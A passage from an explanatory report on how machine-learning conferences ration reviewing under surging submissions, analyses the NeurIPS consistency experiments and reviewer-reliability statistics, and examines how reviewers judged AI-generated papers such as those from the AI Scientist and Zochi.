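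TMLR's limit is more generous to large teams than the harmonic quota, so it loses the guarantee against padding author lists. To allow nine papers instead of five, the formula has to replace each 1/*j* in the harmonic number with 1/*j*ᵖ, where *p* is about 0.54. Shah warns that padding can benefit an author whenever *p* is below 1. In his credit model, two solo papers earn their author 2 units of credit. If the same author adds eight names to every paper and remains first author, nine papers earn 9/*H*(9), or about 3.2 units.

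However, co-authors who lend their names use up their own budgets. Nine researchers can submit 18 solo papers, but only nine papers if all their names are on every one. If they took turns as lead author, each would earn 1 unit of credit instead of 2. Padding the author list therefore works only with co-authors who don't need their budgets, such as friends who never planned to submit to TMLR, and they aren't hard to find. TMLR requires every author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution but, like ICLR, has difficulty checking this. It bars LLMs from authorship, so lone researchers can't use less of their budget by listing the system that wrote the paper. It also threatens lifetime bans for people who open duplicate accounts.

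The rule is hardest on independent researchers who write alone, though they can double their budget by becoming reviewers. It can also block a team's paper if any one author has too little budget left. Even a desk-rejected paper uses up budget.

In a pilot that began in July 2026, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* allows three submissions a year but stops an author after two desk rejections. If the editors send at least one of the first two papers to reviewers, the author may submit a third, whatever the reviewers decide. The rule mainly restricts people who submit papers that editors can quickly see are unsuitable.

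It is still unclear how much submission caps reduce reviewers' workloads. JPART plans to evaluate its pilot in June 2027. Some computer science venues already have caps, such as 25 papers per author at CVPR 2026 and 12 a year at the database conference VLDB, but they don't appear to have published before-and-after comparisons of workload.

### Fees and extra reviewing

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) charged for submissions in 2026. Its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) set a fee of $100 per paper and waived it for any paper whose authors had no other submission. The fee was meant to favour "quality over quantity". Organisers had found that as submissions grew, reviewers bid less carefully, participated less in discussions and wrote fewer constructive reviews.

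A researcher who submits a second paper loses the waiver on the first, so the second adds $200 to the bill. Each further paper costs $100, up to a separate cap of eight. Fees also make each acceptance more expensive for researchers with weak papers. At $100 per paper, someone whose papers each have a 5% chance of acceptance would pay $2,000 on average for one acceptance, while someone with a 50% chance would pay $200. That is a good argument for fees, but $2,000 may still be cheap for a publication that helps someone get a job.

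For a funded laboratory, $100 is small compared with the cost of sending someone to Bremen to present the paper, as IJCAI required. A student without funding may struggle to pay it, and she can lose the waiver because her supervisor is on another paper. Authors have a reason to leave names off a paper under IJCAI's fee, but to add them under ICLR's limit on newcomers. Someone who generates eight papers could also avoid the fee by putting each under a different friend's name.

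IJCAI spends the fees on its reviewers. Its *PPI Reviewer Benefits* divides qualifying reviewers into gold, silver and bronze tiers. To reach gold, they must finish every compulsory stage on time, lead discussions with authors and take on extra reviews. If a paper needs four reviews, its fee comes to $25 per review. That is far less than a specialist's time is worth, so it works better as a thank-you than as pay.

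The fee did not make the conference smaller. DFKI (2026), a German AI research centre, reports that IJCAI accepted 858 of 6,342 submissions across the main conference and its associated tracks. MyHuiban, an unofficial conference listing, gives 5,404 submissions for 2025 and 5,651 for 2024. By these counts, submissions rose by 17% in 2026 after a small fall in 2025, although the 2026 total may cover more tracks. That is slow growth compared with AAAI or ICLR. The fee may have slowed it, but IJCAI was already growing more slowly than they were.

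Organisers can also require authors who submit papers to review others. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main computational linguistics conferences, required submitting authors to write more reviews in its May 2026 cycle. Submissions had grown by 62% since January, to 17,087, while the pool of qualified reviewers had grown by only 23%, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026). The organisers apologised for giving authors poor notice.

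Requiring authors to review in proportion to their submissions is in principle fairer than a cap, because those who create more reviewing work also do more of it, and nobody has to hold back a good paper. ACL Rolling Review was already asking prolific authors to do this in 2025. But newcomers can't do their share if they aren't qualified to review, and a resentful author can meet the requirement with a careless review.

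### Publishing rejected papers under their authors' names

After decisions are made, ICLR publishes every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names. If authors withdraw after the submission deadline, ICLR reveals their names at once, so they can't stay anonymous by withdrawing after bad reviews. The ICLR chairs argue that people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to put their names to the paper publicly, whatever the outcome.

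This policy adds no work for reviewers and doesn't limit anyone with several good papers, but it isn't enough on its own. ICLR has followed it since it began its experiment with open reviewing, and still received a large number of poor papers in 2026. The policy may have deterred others, but it's unclear how many because there is no comparable conference without it.

Honest authors are harmed too. If they resubmit a rejected paper under the same title, reviewers at the next conference can easily find out who wrote it, which undermines double-blind review. TMLR avoids this problem by keeping rejected papers public but letting authors decide whether to reveal their names. Authors who reveal their names cannot submit a revised version to the journal.

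Public records of rejected papers could make resubmission rules, another form of rationing, easier to enforce. IJCAI requires authors to declare whether another conference has rejected their paper in the past 12 months, and to upload the rejected version with its reviews. Reviewers see this file only after submitting their own reviews. IJCAI encourages them to reject the paper if the authors haven't corrected factual errors that earlier reviewers pointed out. Authors have a reason to hide a rejection, but organisers can look for the paper in ICLR's public archive.

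### Rejecting weak papers sooner

Caps and fees are meant to reduce the number of submissions, while early rejection reduces the time reviewers spend on the papers that are submitted. AAAI's two-stage process, described above, is one example of early rejection. IJCAI also began with two reviews per paper in 2026. If both reviews were of good quality and neither was sufficiently positive, it rejected the paper without letting the authors respond. The remaining papers went to more reviewers.

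If each stage assigns two reviews and the first rejects a fraction *r* of papers, the average paper uses 2 + 2(1 − *r*) reviews. Rejecting half the papers in the first stage lowers the average from four reviews to three, which saves a quarter. The saving stays below half unless the first stage rejects every paper.

Mistaken early rejections harm authors. If two reviewers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good paper, and their mistakes are independent, both will reject it 9% of the time. Its authors will then have no chance to correct a misreading. The true figure would probably be higher, because a confusing passage can mislead both reviewers. Early rejection may also catch fewer machine-written papers than organisers hope, because fluent prose helps a paper pass a first reading.

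The quickest method is to let an area chair reject a paper before review. Li and colleagues note that NeurIPS tried this in 2020. At TMLR, an action editor can reject a paper at once if it is out of scope, of poor quality or unlikely to meet the journal's criteria, or if the journal lacks reviewers with the right expertise. Rejecting papers for lack of reviewers could hurt authors who work on unusual topics, regardless of their papers' merits.

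Each such rejection spares several reviewers, but it adds to the work of area chairs, who are even harder to find. ACL Rolling Review had only nine more qualified area chairs in May 2026 than in January, and their average load rose from about seven papers to 12. Area chairs could easily reject plainly incoherent papers, but to reject a plausible one fairly, they would have to read it almost as closely as a reviewer does.

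## How far a panel of reviewers can be trusted

Organisers can test reviewers' decisions by giving the same papers to two panels that have no contact with each other and seeing whether they agree. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021. Both times, the second panel rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

### The two NeurIPS experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment they ran as program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They randomly picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and randomly split the reviewers into two groups. They divided the area chairs by hand so that each group covered the necessary subjects. Both groups reviewed all the chosen papers, and each paper's authors replied to the two groups separately. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either group recommended it.

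Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that the 2021 program chairs repeated the test when the conference was more than five times as large. The chairs drew a new pair of panels for each chosen paper and did not tell either panel that a second copy existed.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
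| Both panels accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one panel accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither panel accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both panels had drawn lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other panel turned down | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other panel accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 23% disagreement rate and the loss of half of the accepted papers both come from the same 203 papers. The disagreement rate sounds milder because most submissions were accepted by neither panel, and these easy agreements keep the overall rate low. The panels still did about a third better than a lottery.

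The 2014 figure for accepted papers is imprecise because each panel accepted only about 40. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second panel would have accepted between 38% and just over 60% of them. The 2021 sample is much larger, but the 580 papers that neither panel accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Leaving these out raises the rate of disagreement to 26.6%. Some authors also put more work into answering the panel that seemed more likely to accept their paper, which may have made the other panel harsher.

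Many of the disagreements were over close calls. Area chairs in 2021 could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and the rate of disagreement falls to 16.0% if these cases count as agreement. When the organisers later showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other panel's reviews, they called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own panel's decision in 45%, and thought the other panel had been right in only 7%. But on 24 papers, each panel was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

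The area chairs' markings also allowed Beygelzimer and colleagues to estimate what a stricter or more generous conference would have done.

| Papers treated as accepted | Acceptance rate | Share the other panel would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or as "spotlights" | 3.1% | 88.8% |
| Actual acceptances, minus the doubtful ones | 16.0% | 63.2% |
| Actual acceptances | 22.7% | 50.6% |
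| Actual acceptances, plus the near misses | 34.4% | 42.7% |

A lottery would also repeat fewer of its choices if it accepted fewer papers, but the panels' advantage over a lottery shrinks too, from 35% at the actual acceptance rate to 8% for talks and spotlights. Some of that drop is expected, because chairs choose talks and spotlights partly for their broad appeal, which is a matter of taste. Still, if a conference responds to a surge in submissions by accepting a smaller share of them, its decisions will probably become more arbitrary. AAAI 2027's acceptance rate of 13% is already well below the rates in the NeurIPS experiments.

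### Consistent decisions can still be wrong

Consistency between panels doesn't imply that their decisions are correct. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two panels that accept whichever papers have the most references, which would agree perfectly even though they chose badly. They even see some value in inconsistency. If panels are going to make mistakes, it may be better that they make different ones, because a mistake that every panel makes would shut out the same kind of paper everywhere.

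"Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review: Revisiting the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment" compares reviewers' scores with citations seven years later, since there is no list of the papers that the conference should have accepted. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers that could be traced, the correlation was weak but detectable (0.22). The paper concludes that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. At least 427 of the 1,264 rejected papers appeared at other venues, and one rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

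Citations are a flawed test because they measure how much attention a paper gets, which is closer to significance than to correctness. The accepted papers also had a fairly narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also leads to more citations.

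The 2021 experiment gives a little direct evidence about missed errors. In some disagreements, one panel had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. NeurIPS rejected four papers for a "fatal flaw" after one panel had recommended accepting them, one as a spotlight. That is about 1% of the 302 papers that at least one panel accepted. This figure leaves out errors that both panels missed, which matter most to a reader who relies on the published paper.

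In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared what the panels wrote in the 2021 reviews. They used an LLM to split the public reviews of 298 papers into separate claims and match those that made the same point. The other panel raised only about a third of the points that a reviewer made. They estimate from this overlap that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that would eventually come up if the organisers kept adding similar reviewers, and that a panel of three or four raises about 18%. Many of these issues are surely minor, so the 6% figure doesn't measure the share of serious errors that a reviewer catches. But reviewers notice very different things, which helps explain why their scores differ.

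Some of the criticisms were also wrong. For 101 papers, the LLM compared each concrete criticism with the published version and found that the paper contradicted 18.2% of them. This figure may overstate the error rate, because authors could have added a missing experiment or citation after the review. Criticisms made by both panels were no more likely to be right than those made by only one.

Area chairs did not filter out reviewers' mistakes. An issue raised by one reviewer reached the area chair's written decision 5.7% of the time, and an issue raised by three or more reached it 56.5% of the time. Whether the criticism was correct made no clear difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the area chair "filters by consensus, not by truth". Consensus may be a reasonable way to judge significance, which depends on what the community thinks, but it is a poor way to judge correctness, because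 the one reviewer who checks a proof may be the only one who finds its error.

### Newer estimates

No conference seems to have repeated the experiment since 2021. It burdens reviewers, because judging 10% of the papers twice adds about 10% to the reviewing work.

The nearest substitute is a statistical estimate by Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Huang estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the papers and how much from the reviewers, then simulated two panels for every paper that received a decision. With the number of reviewers that ICLR used each year, the simulated panels disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. For 2025 the rate was 24.2%, and the second panel would have rejected about a third of the papers the first accepted. That is lower than the half at NeurIPS, but ICLR also accepted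 a larger share of the papers it decided on, which makes an accepted paper more likely to be accepted again.

These estimates are probably too low. When Huang applied the method to the conditions of the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9% disagreement, while the actual figure was 26.6%. One likely reason is that the public scores reflect reviewers' views after the discussion, when they had seen each other's opinions and moved closer together. Another is that the simulated area chairs followed a fixed rule, whereas real ones vary in how they decide.

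There is only weak evidence that reviewing has become noisier as conferences have grown, although the idea is plausible and many researchers believe it. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) builds it into a mathematical model, on the grounds that overloaded reviewers spend less time on each paper and organisers have to recruit less qualified people. However, Beygelzimer and colleagues found no increase in noise between 2014 and 2021. In the ICLR data, disagreement between panels of two rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year, but Huang attributes roughly two-thirds of that to authors withdrawing more of their low-scoring papers, which leaves a higher proportion of close calls. The data also end before the steepest growth in submissions, so they can't rule out a sharp rise in noise since then.

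### Why more reviewers help

Suppose that each reviewer's score is the sum of the paper's quality and a personal error, and that different reviewers' errors are independent. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper. Then *ρ* is also the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality, and 1 − *ρ* is the share that comes from error. Averaging *k* reviews leaves the quality part as it is and divides the error part by *k*. The reliability of the average, meaning the share of its variation that comes from quality, is therefore

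*ρ* / (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*) = *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

This is also the expected correlation between the average scores of two independent panels of *k* reviewers, so the NeurIPS experiments can be used to find *ρ*. The panels' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.586 in 2021. For 2021, Huang calculates a *ρ* of 0.26 assuming four reviewers per panel and 0.32 assuming three. The 2014 result gives 0.29 with three reviewers.

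With *ρ* at 0.3, a single review has a reliability of 0.30, three together have 0.56, four have 0.63 and six have 0.72. Each extra reviewer adds less but takes just as much time. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) use a simulation fitted to the two experiments to estimate how the number of reviews affects decisions. With three reviews, a paper in the top 10% but not the top 3% has a 74% chance of acceptance. With eight, the chance rises to 90%, but at two hours per review the work per paper rises from six hours to 16. They put NeurIPS's 2026 submissions at 30,709, so one extra review of each paper would take about 61,000 hours.

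"Quality" in this model means whatever reviewers' judgements have in common. If every reviewer overrates papers on fashionable topics, the formula counts that preference as quality, and neither NeurIPS experiment could have detected it.

### How shared errors undo the benefit

Averaging removes errors only if they differ between reviewers. If every member of a panel misreads the same confusing figure, adding another person who also misreads it doesn't help. Let *c* be the correlation between reviewers' errors. The average of *k* reviews then contains as much error as the average of

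*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

independent reviews. Four reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.6 independent ones, and no number of such reviewers is worth more than two.

The table shows the effect on reliability when quality accounts for 30% of the variation in individual scores.

| Reviewers | Reliability if errors are independent | Effective number if *c* = 0.5 | Reliability if *c* = 0.5 |
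|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 1.8 | 0.43 |

Shared errors also make a panel look more reliable than it is. If *c* is 0.5, the correlation between two reviewers' scores is 0.65 instead of 0.30, because they share mistakes as well as sound judgements. An organiser who put 0.65 into the first formula would calculate a reliability of 0.88 for four reviewers, but the true figure is 0.41.

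The 2014 data hint that reviewers on the same panel make correlated errors. Cortes and Lawrence used all the scores from that year to estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the variation in individual scores was common to everyone who reviewed the paper. If reviewers' errors had been independent, the average scores of two three-person panels would have had a correlation of 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. A correlation of about 0.2 between errors within a panel would explain the gap, and would make three reviewers about as informative as two independent ones. This is a rough calculation from a small sample, and it leaves out errors that both panels shared.

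Discussion is a likely source of shared error. It seems to bring members of the same panel closer together. Huang cites a study of ICLR in which disagreement within panels fell by 9% to 10% after the authors replied. Yet in 2021 the correlation between the two panels' average scores barely changed between the first reviews (0.575) and the final ones (0.586). Discussion is still worth having, since it lets a reviewer who has found a real error convince the others, but organisers shouldn't assume a panel is right because its members ended up agreeing.

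Machine-written papers may add to the problem because their fluent prose can mislead every reviewer in the same way. Reviewers who consult the same AI system may also pick up the same mistakes. *APRES* (2026) found that LLMs on a panel agree with each other more than human panelists do, especially if the models come from the same family.

### Why noise matters more when papers are cheap

If a paper has probability *p* of acceptance at each submission, the probability of at least one acceptance in *n* submissions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A weak paper with a 10% chance per submission has a 41% chance of being accepted at least once in five submissions.

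A 10% chance of acceptance is realistic for a weak paper. At NeurIPS 2021, a paper that one panel rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, papers in the bottom half have a 5% chance of acceptance on average, and they make up about a tenth of all accepted papers.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the chance of acceptance stays the same, but neither is quite true. Some weak papers have a flaw that every panel will notice, while others have a flaw that few will. If half of them have a 20% chance each time and the other half have none, the average is still 10%, but only 34% will get in within five attempts. But authors can use each set of reviews to fix the most visible problems, which raises their chances at the next conference.

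Resubmitting helps good papers too, but proportionally less. A paper with a 50% chance of acceptance per attempt is five times as likely to get in on the first try as a weak paper with a 10% chance. After five tries, their chances are 97% and 41%, so the good paper is only 2.4 times as likely to have been accepted.

A 10% chance of acceptance is more attractive when papers take little effort to write, so the share of weak submissions can rise. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 good papers and accepts half of them, and receives 1,000 weak ones and accepts 10%. Weak papers make up 100 of its 600 acceptances, or 17%. If the number of weak papers rises to 5,000 and the panels are as accurate as before, weak papers make up 500 of 1,000 acceptances, or half. The conference could accept fewer papers to keep weak ones out, but it would then reject more good ones too.

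### What organisers can change about a panel

The simplest change is to add reviewers. ICLR went from about three reviews per paper to four in 2021, and Huang estimates that this reduced disagreement from 24.0% to 21.6%. Few conferences have enough reviewers to do much more.

Area chairs can improve on the average score, for instance by discounting a careless review, but they also bring their own opinions. In the simulation, a paper in the top 0.5% has a 37% chance of becoming a talk or spotlight with three reviews and only a 43% chance with eight, because extra reviews don't reduce the differences between the chairs who make the choice. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, if NeurIPS 2021 had selected talks and spotlights by average score alone, the two panels' choices would have overlapped by about 25%, compared with the actual figure of about 11%. This is a good reason to give less weight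 to chairs' personal taste, though not to ignore a chair who has found a specific error.

Another option is to calibrate decisions so that similar papers are held to the same standard. In 2014 the chairs did this statistically, by estimating how harsh or lenient each reviewer was and correcting the scores. Differences in harshness accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Most of the disagreement came from reviewers liking different papers, which correcting for harshness cannot fix.

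In 2025, NeurIPS relied more on people. When reviewers disagreed with each other or with the area chair, the program chairs looked for agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair. NeurIPS reports that many area chairs argued for papers their reviewers disliked, and often succeeded. Other area chairs found serious problems after authors had replied to the reviews, and the conference rejected some highly rated papers as a result. Those papers' authors could not respond, because another round of replies would have taken weeks. The program chairs also checked many decisions that didn't match the scores, but they didn't have time to check them all.

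This kind of calibration can correct a panel's mistakes, but it depends heavily on two people, one of whom may never have done the job. The program chairs judged that decisions were consistent with the standards of earlier years, mainly because the acceptance rate was similar and decisions generally matched the scores. Neither fact shows that a second set of chairs would have made the same choices. NeurIPS also relied less on reviewers' bids that year and more on automatic matching, because some people had used bids to get assigned their friends' papers. The program chairs believe the automatic matching added noise of its own.

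In 2025, scores in the Datasets and Benchmarks track were so close together that they barely separated the papers. root reports that senior area chairs therefore ranked the papers they oversaw, and had to justify in writing the rank of any paper that scored below the track's average of 4.25. Ranking forces a choice between papers with the same score, but each senior area chair ranks a different set, so it doesn't show whether fifth place in one set is better than tenth in another. Under the 2026 main-track handbook, each area chair gets papers from a single subject where possible, and senior area chairs are grouped with area chairs from the same subject. That should make similar papers easier to compare, but it may also let the prejudices of a small field go unchallenged.

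Reviewers can also disagree because they apply different standards. One may reject a theory paper for having no experiments, while another sees no need for any. NeurIPS (2026) introduced contribution types this year to prevent such misunderstandings. All types use the same review form, but reviewers interpret its criteria according to the paper's type.

| Contribution type | What reviewers should look for |
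|---|---|
| General | Sound claims and new insight, which need not come from a new method |
| Theory | Correct proofs and suitable assumptions; experiments are optional |
| Use-Inspired | A real need outside machine learning, with methods and data that fit it |
| Concept & Feasibility | A highly original idea, well supported even if one paper cannot fully test it |
| Negative Results | A surprising failure that matters, with an analysis of why it happens |

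As an example of a negative result, NeurIPS describes a proof that a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a straight line, cannot follow a curved boundary. The result is rigorous, clear and important, but reviewers should reject it as unoriginal because it would surprise nobody.

Contribution types should reduce disagreements about what a paper needs to contain. They are less likely to help when two reviewers agree that originality is essential but disagree about whether the paper is original. They also depend on authors choosing well, since nobody can change the type after submission. Cortes and Lawrence had suggested going further, by scoring rigour, clarity, originality and significance separately and having the program committee decide how to combine the scores. NeurIPS collects similar scores but still lets each reviewer decide how much each counts towards the overall score.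 NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published any data on whether the types made panels more consistent.

Liu and colleagues propose giving all of a paper's reviewers the same checklist of common problems, which an LLM has already checked against the paper. In a small study with 20 people, a checklist learned from old NeurIPS reviews cut the error in their rankings by about half, measured against the 2021 conference's ranking. The result therefore shows that the checklist helped people reproduce the 2021 panels' judgement, including any mistakes those panels had in common. With a shared checklist, reviewers may also concentrate on the listed items and overlook the same problems, so that they agree more because they make the same errors.

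## How reviewers have judged papers written by AI

Review panels disagree so often that a single acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good, but most headlines about AI-written research have come from single acceptances. In the best documented case, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners submitted three papers generated entirely by AI to an ICLR workshop in early 2025, and one scored high enough to be accepted.

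### The AI Scientist

The papers came from the AI Scientist, a system that combines existing LLMs and assigns each a task. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases. The system first proposes research ideas, searches a database of published papers, and drops ideas too close to existing work. It then writes and runs the code for the experiments. Next, it fills in a blank conference template from its notes and graphs, and looks for papers to cite. Finally, an LLM-based reviewer scores the manuscript.

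The experiments are the most elaborate part. The system writes several versions of a program and runs them in parallel. A version fails if it crashes, or if a model that can read images finds a fault in its graphs, such as a missing legend. The system tries to repair some of the failures and refines the most promising working versions, so the attempts form a branching tree. It first searches for a basic prototype, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and varies parts of the method to see which matter. A paper takes several hours to produce, and sometimes more than 15. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports an estimate by Jeff Clune, the project's principal investigator, that each paper costs about $140.

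### From forty ideas to three papers

The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was for papers about methods that had not worked as hoped. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that they gave their system the workshop's theme and got about 20 ideas. They got about 20 more by asking for ideas in practical fields such as agriculture and public health. They chose three of these ideas, ran the whole process several times for each, and submitted the best manuscript on each without editing the code, results or text.

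Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering, the system would have written the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is a fair reply to anyone who doubts that an AI system wrote them. But "one in three" isn't the system's success rate, because it leaves out the manuscripts that the team discarded. As part of the filtering, the team required that the code correctly implement the idea, which reviewers rarely have time to check. The trial therefore tested an AI system together with experts who chose which of its papers to submit. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit.

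### The scores

The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. Reviewers knew beforehand that some papers might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. Yamada and colleagues also write that reviewers learned of the experiment only afterwards, which seems to contradict the advance warning unless they mean the details of the experiment.

One of three papers written by AI received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, where 6 is a weak accept. Its average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions, at a workshop that accepted 70%. The other two scored too low to be accepted. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the organisers didn't write a meta-review of the successful paper because they already knew the team would withdraw it. The organisers could in theory have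 overruled the reviewers, but they told the team they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper.

The paper describes a failed attempt to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. During training, the system penalised a network if its internal representation changed a lot from one step of the input to the next. The penalty did not significantly improve results on artificial arithmetic problems and sometimes made them worse. Reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result, but wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have worked and tests on other tasks and types of network. One of the reviewers who gave a 6 reported a confidence of 2, the level for someone who quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

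### What the reviewers missed

When the team examined the code, it found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. The test was meant to show how a network handles expressions it hasn't seen before, so with this much overlap the accuracy figures partly measure memory. The negative result may still be true, but the experiment is poor evidence for it. Yamada and colleagues' summary of the reviews includes no criticism of the overlap.

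The team also found the description of the method misleading. Readers might think that the penalty applied to the network's hidden states (its running memory), when it applied to the embeddings (the numerical codes for the symbols it reads). The reviewer who gave a 7 made this mistake when describing the method, and was confident in the review. Elsewhere in the paper, a graph contradicted the text, a caption described a curve incorrectly, and a well-known type of network from 1997 was credited to a 2016 textbook.

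Yamada and colleagues still judged the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for a workshop. That seems generous given the overlap, but nobody seems to have inspected the code behind the other 40 submissions in the same way, and some may have been no better.

One success in three attempts is too little data to estimate how often the system would succeed, since it is statistically compatible with any rate from about 1% to 91%. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could "sure" get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%. If each of the student's papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one of three would get in 97% of the time, and no more than one would get in 22% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with the AI Scientist being as good as an average author at that workshop, or much worse. It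 does show that an AI system can write a paper that satisfies three reviewers who know that some submissions may be AI-generated. The team thought that none of the three papers was good enough for ICLR's main conference.

### Better models, better papers

Lu and colleagues' full account of the AI Scientist appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. They ran the system with a series of LLMs released up to mid-2025 and had their automated reviewer score the resulting papers. Papers written with newer models scored higher, which is evidence that the system's papers improve as the underlying models do.

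This evidence depends on the automated reviewer, which Lu and colleagues tested against real ICLR decisions. They report its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers it would accept and the share of rejected papers it would reject. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy matched that of the human panels in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, but it made the opposite kind of mistake.

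| | Human panels, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% |

The LLM reviewer would accept half of the papers people rejected, so it is lenient on weak work. Lu and colleagues' estimate that the system's average paper is now close to borderline for a workshop may therefore be too high. The upward trend is more convincing because the reviewer is equally lenient on papers from old and new models, although newer models may also write in a style that an LLM prefers. The best models in the comparison are well over a year old, so current systems could probably do better.

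### Zochi at a main conference

In 2025 the company Intology reported that the main conference of ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, had accepted a paper by its AI system Zochi on security weaknesses in LLMs. According to Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025*, the paper's meta-review score of 4 put it in the top 8.2% of submissions. ACL had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before, so the main conference was a much harder test than a workshop.

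People did more of the work than in the AI Scientist trial. Intology's staff supplied the general topic, made the figures, formatted citations and fixed small errors. They also verified all the results and code before submission and wrote the replies to reviewers, which can change a paper's scores. An earlier version of the paper had been accepted at an ICLR workshop, so the team may have had reviewers' comments to work from. Intology named people as the authors, on the grounds that people remain responsible for the work.

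Zochi's paper is better evidence of quality than the AI Scientist's, but it is still one paper, and Intology doesn't say how many others the system wrote. Acceptance can also be much weaker evidence of quality than it was for Zochi's paper. ICLR 2025's Tiny Papers track aims to be inclusive, and Sakana AI notes that it accepted another group's partly AI-written papers even though their reviewers, on average, recommended rejection.

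### The ethics of testing reviewers

Submitting an AI system's paper to see whether it will pass is an experiment on the reviewers, who provide the data without pay. The AI Scientist team had permission from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers, and approval from an ethics board at the University of British Columbia. The reviewers had received a general warning and could opt out. The team also agreed in advance to withdraw all three papers, whatever the outcome, because researchers had not yet settled how to disclose or evaluate fully automated work.

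TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025) reports that two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, announced acceptances of AI-generated papers at ICLR 2025 workshops. An ICLR spokesperson confirmed that neither had told the conference's leaders beforehand. Several academics criticised both companies on social media.

The companies should have asked an ethics board to approve some concealment. Secrecy makes for a cleaner experiment, since reviewers who have been warned may read more suspiciously than usual. The companies could argue that they did nothing wrong, because reviewers agree to judge whatever authors submit and double-blind review hides the authors' identity on purpose. But reviewers work unpaid on the understanding that they are helping a colleague or improving the literature. If a company only wants to test its product, it gets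 an expert evaluation and an advertisement that the reviewers never agreed to provide.

Requiring the organisers' permission protects other authors, whom an ethics board may overlook. They compete for the same reviewers' attention, and sometimes for a limited number of places, and only the organisers can decide how much of either to give to an experiment. In the AI Scientist trial, Sakana AI and the organisers settled on three papers to avoid overburdening reviewers. If each paper had three reviewers, the experiment used nine reviews. A company that tested its system with 300 papers would need 900 reviews, and withdrawing the papers afterwards would not reduce the time reviewers had spent on them.

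Withdrawal meant that nobody saw the organisers make a real decision, but it had the benefit of keeping a paper with a badly flawed experiment out of the workshop's record. Sakana AI still made all three papers public, with its own critical reviews, so that other researchers could learn from them. It also watermarks the system's papers, and recommends that others do the same, to prevent them from being mistaken for human work later.

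Intology's ACL paper is a harder case. The company wanted to publish the result, checked it and took responsibility for it. In those respects the paper was an ordinary submission, which wouldn't need an ethics board. But Intology also used the acceptance to call Zochi "the first PhD-level agent", which makes the reviewers' verdict part of a product test. The company could easily have told ACL's organisers beforehand.

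### A conference for AI authors

These problems mostly disappear if a venue asks for papers written by AI. Researchers based mainly at Stanford set up such a venue, Agents4Science, which met online on 22 October 2025. AI systems had to do most of the research and writing, and people could be co-authors. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* describes the conference as a "controlled and low-risk environment" for developing norms.

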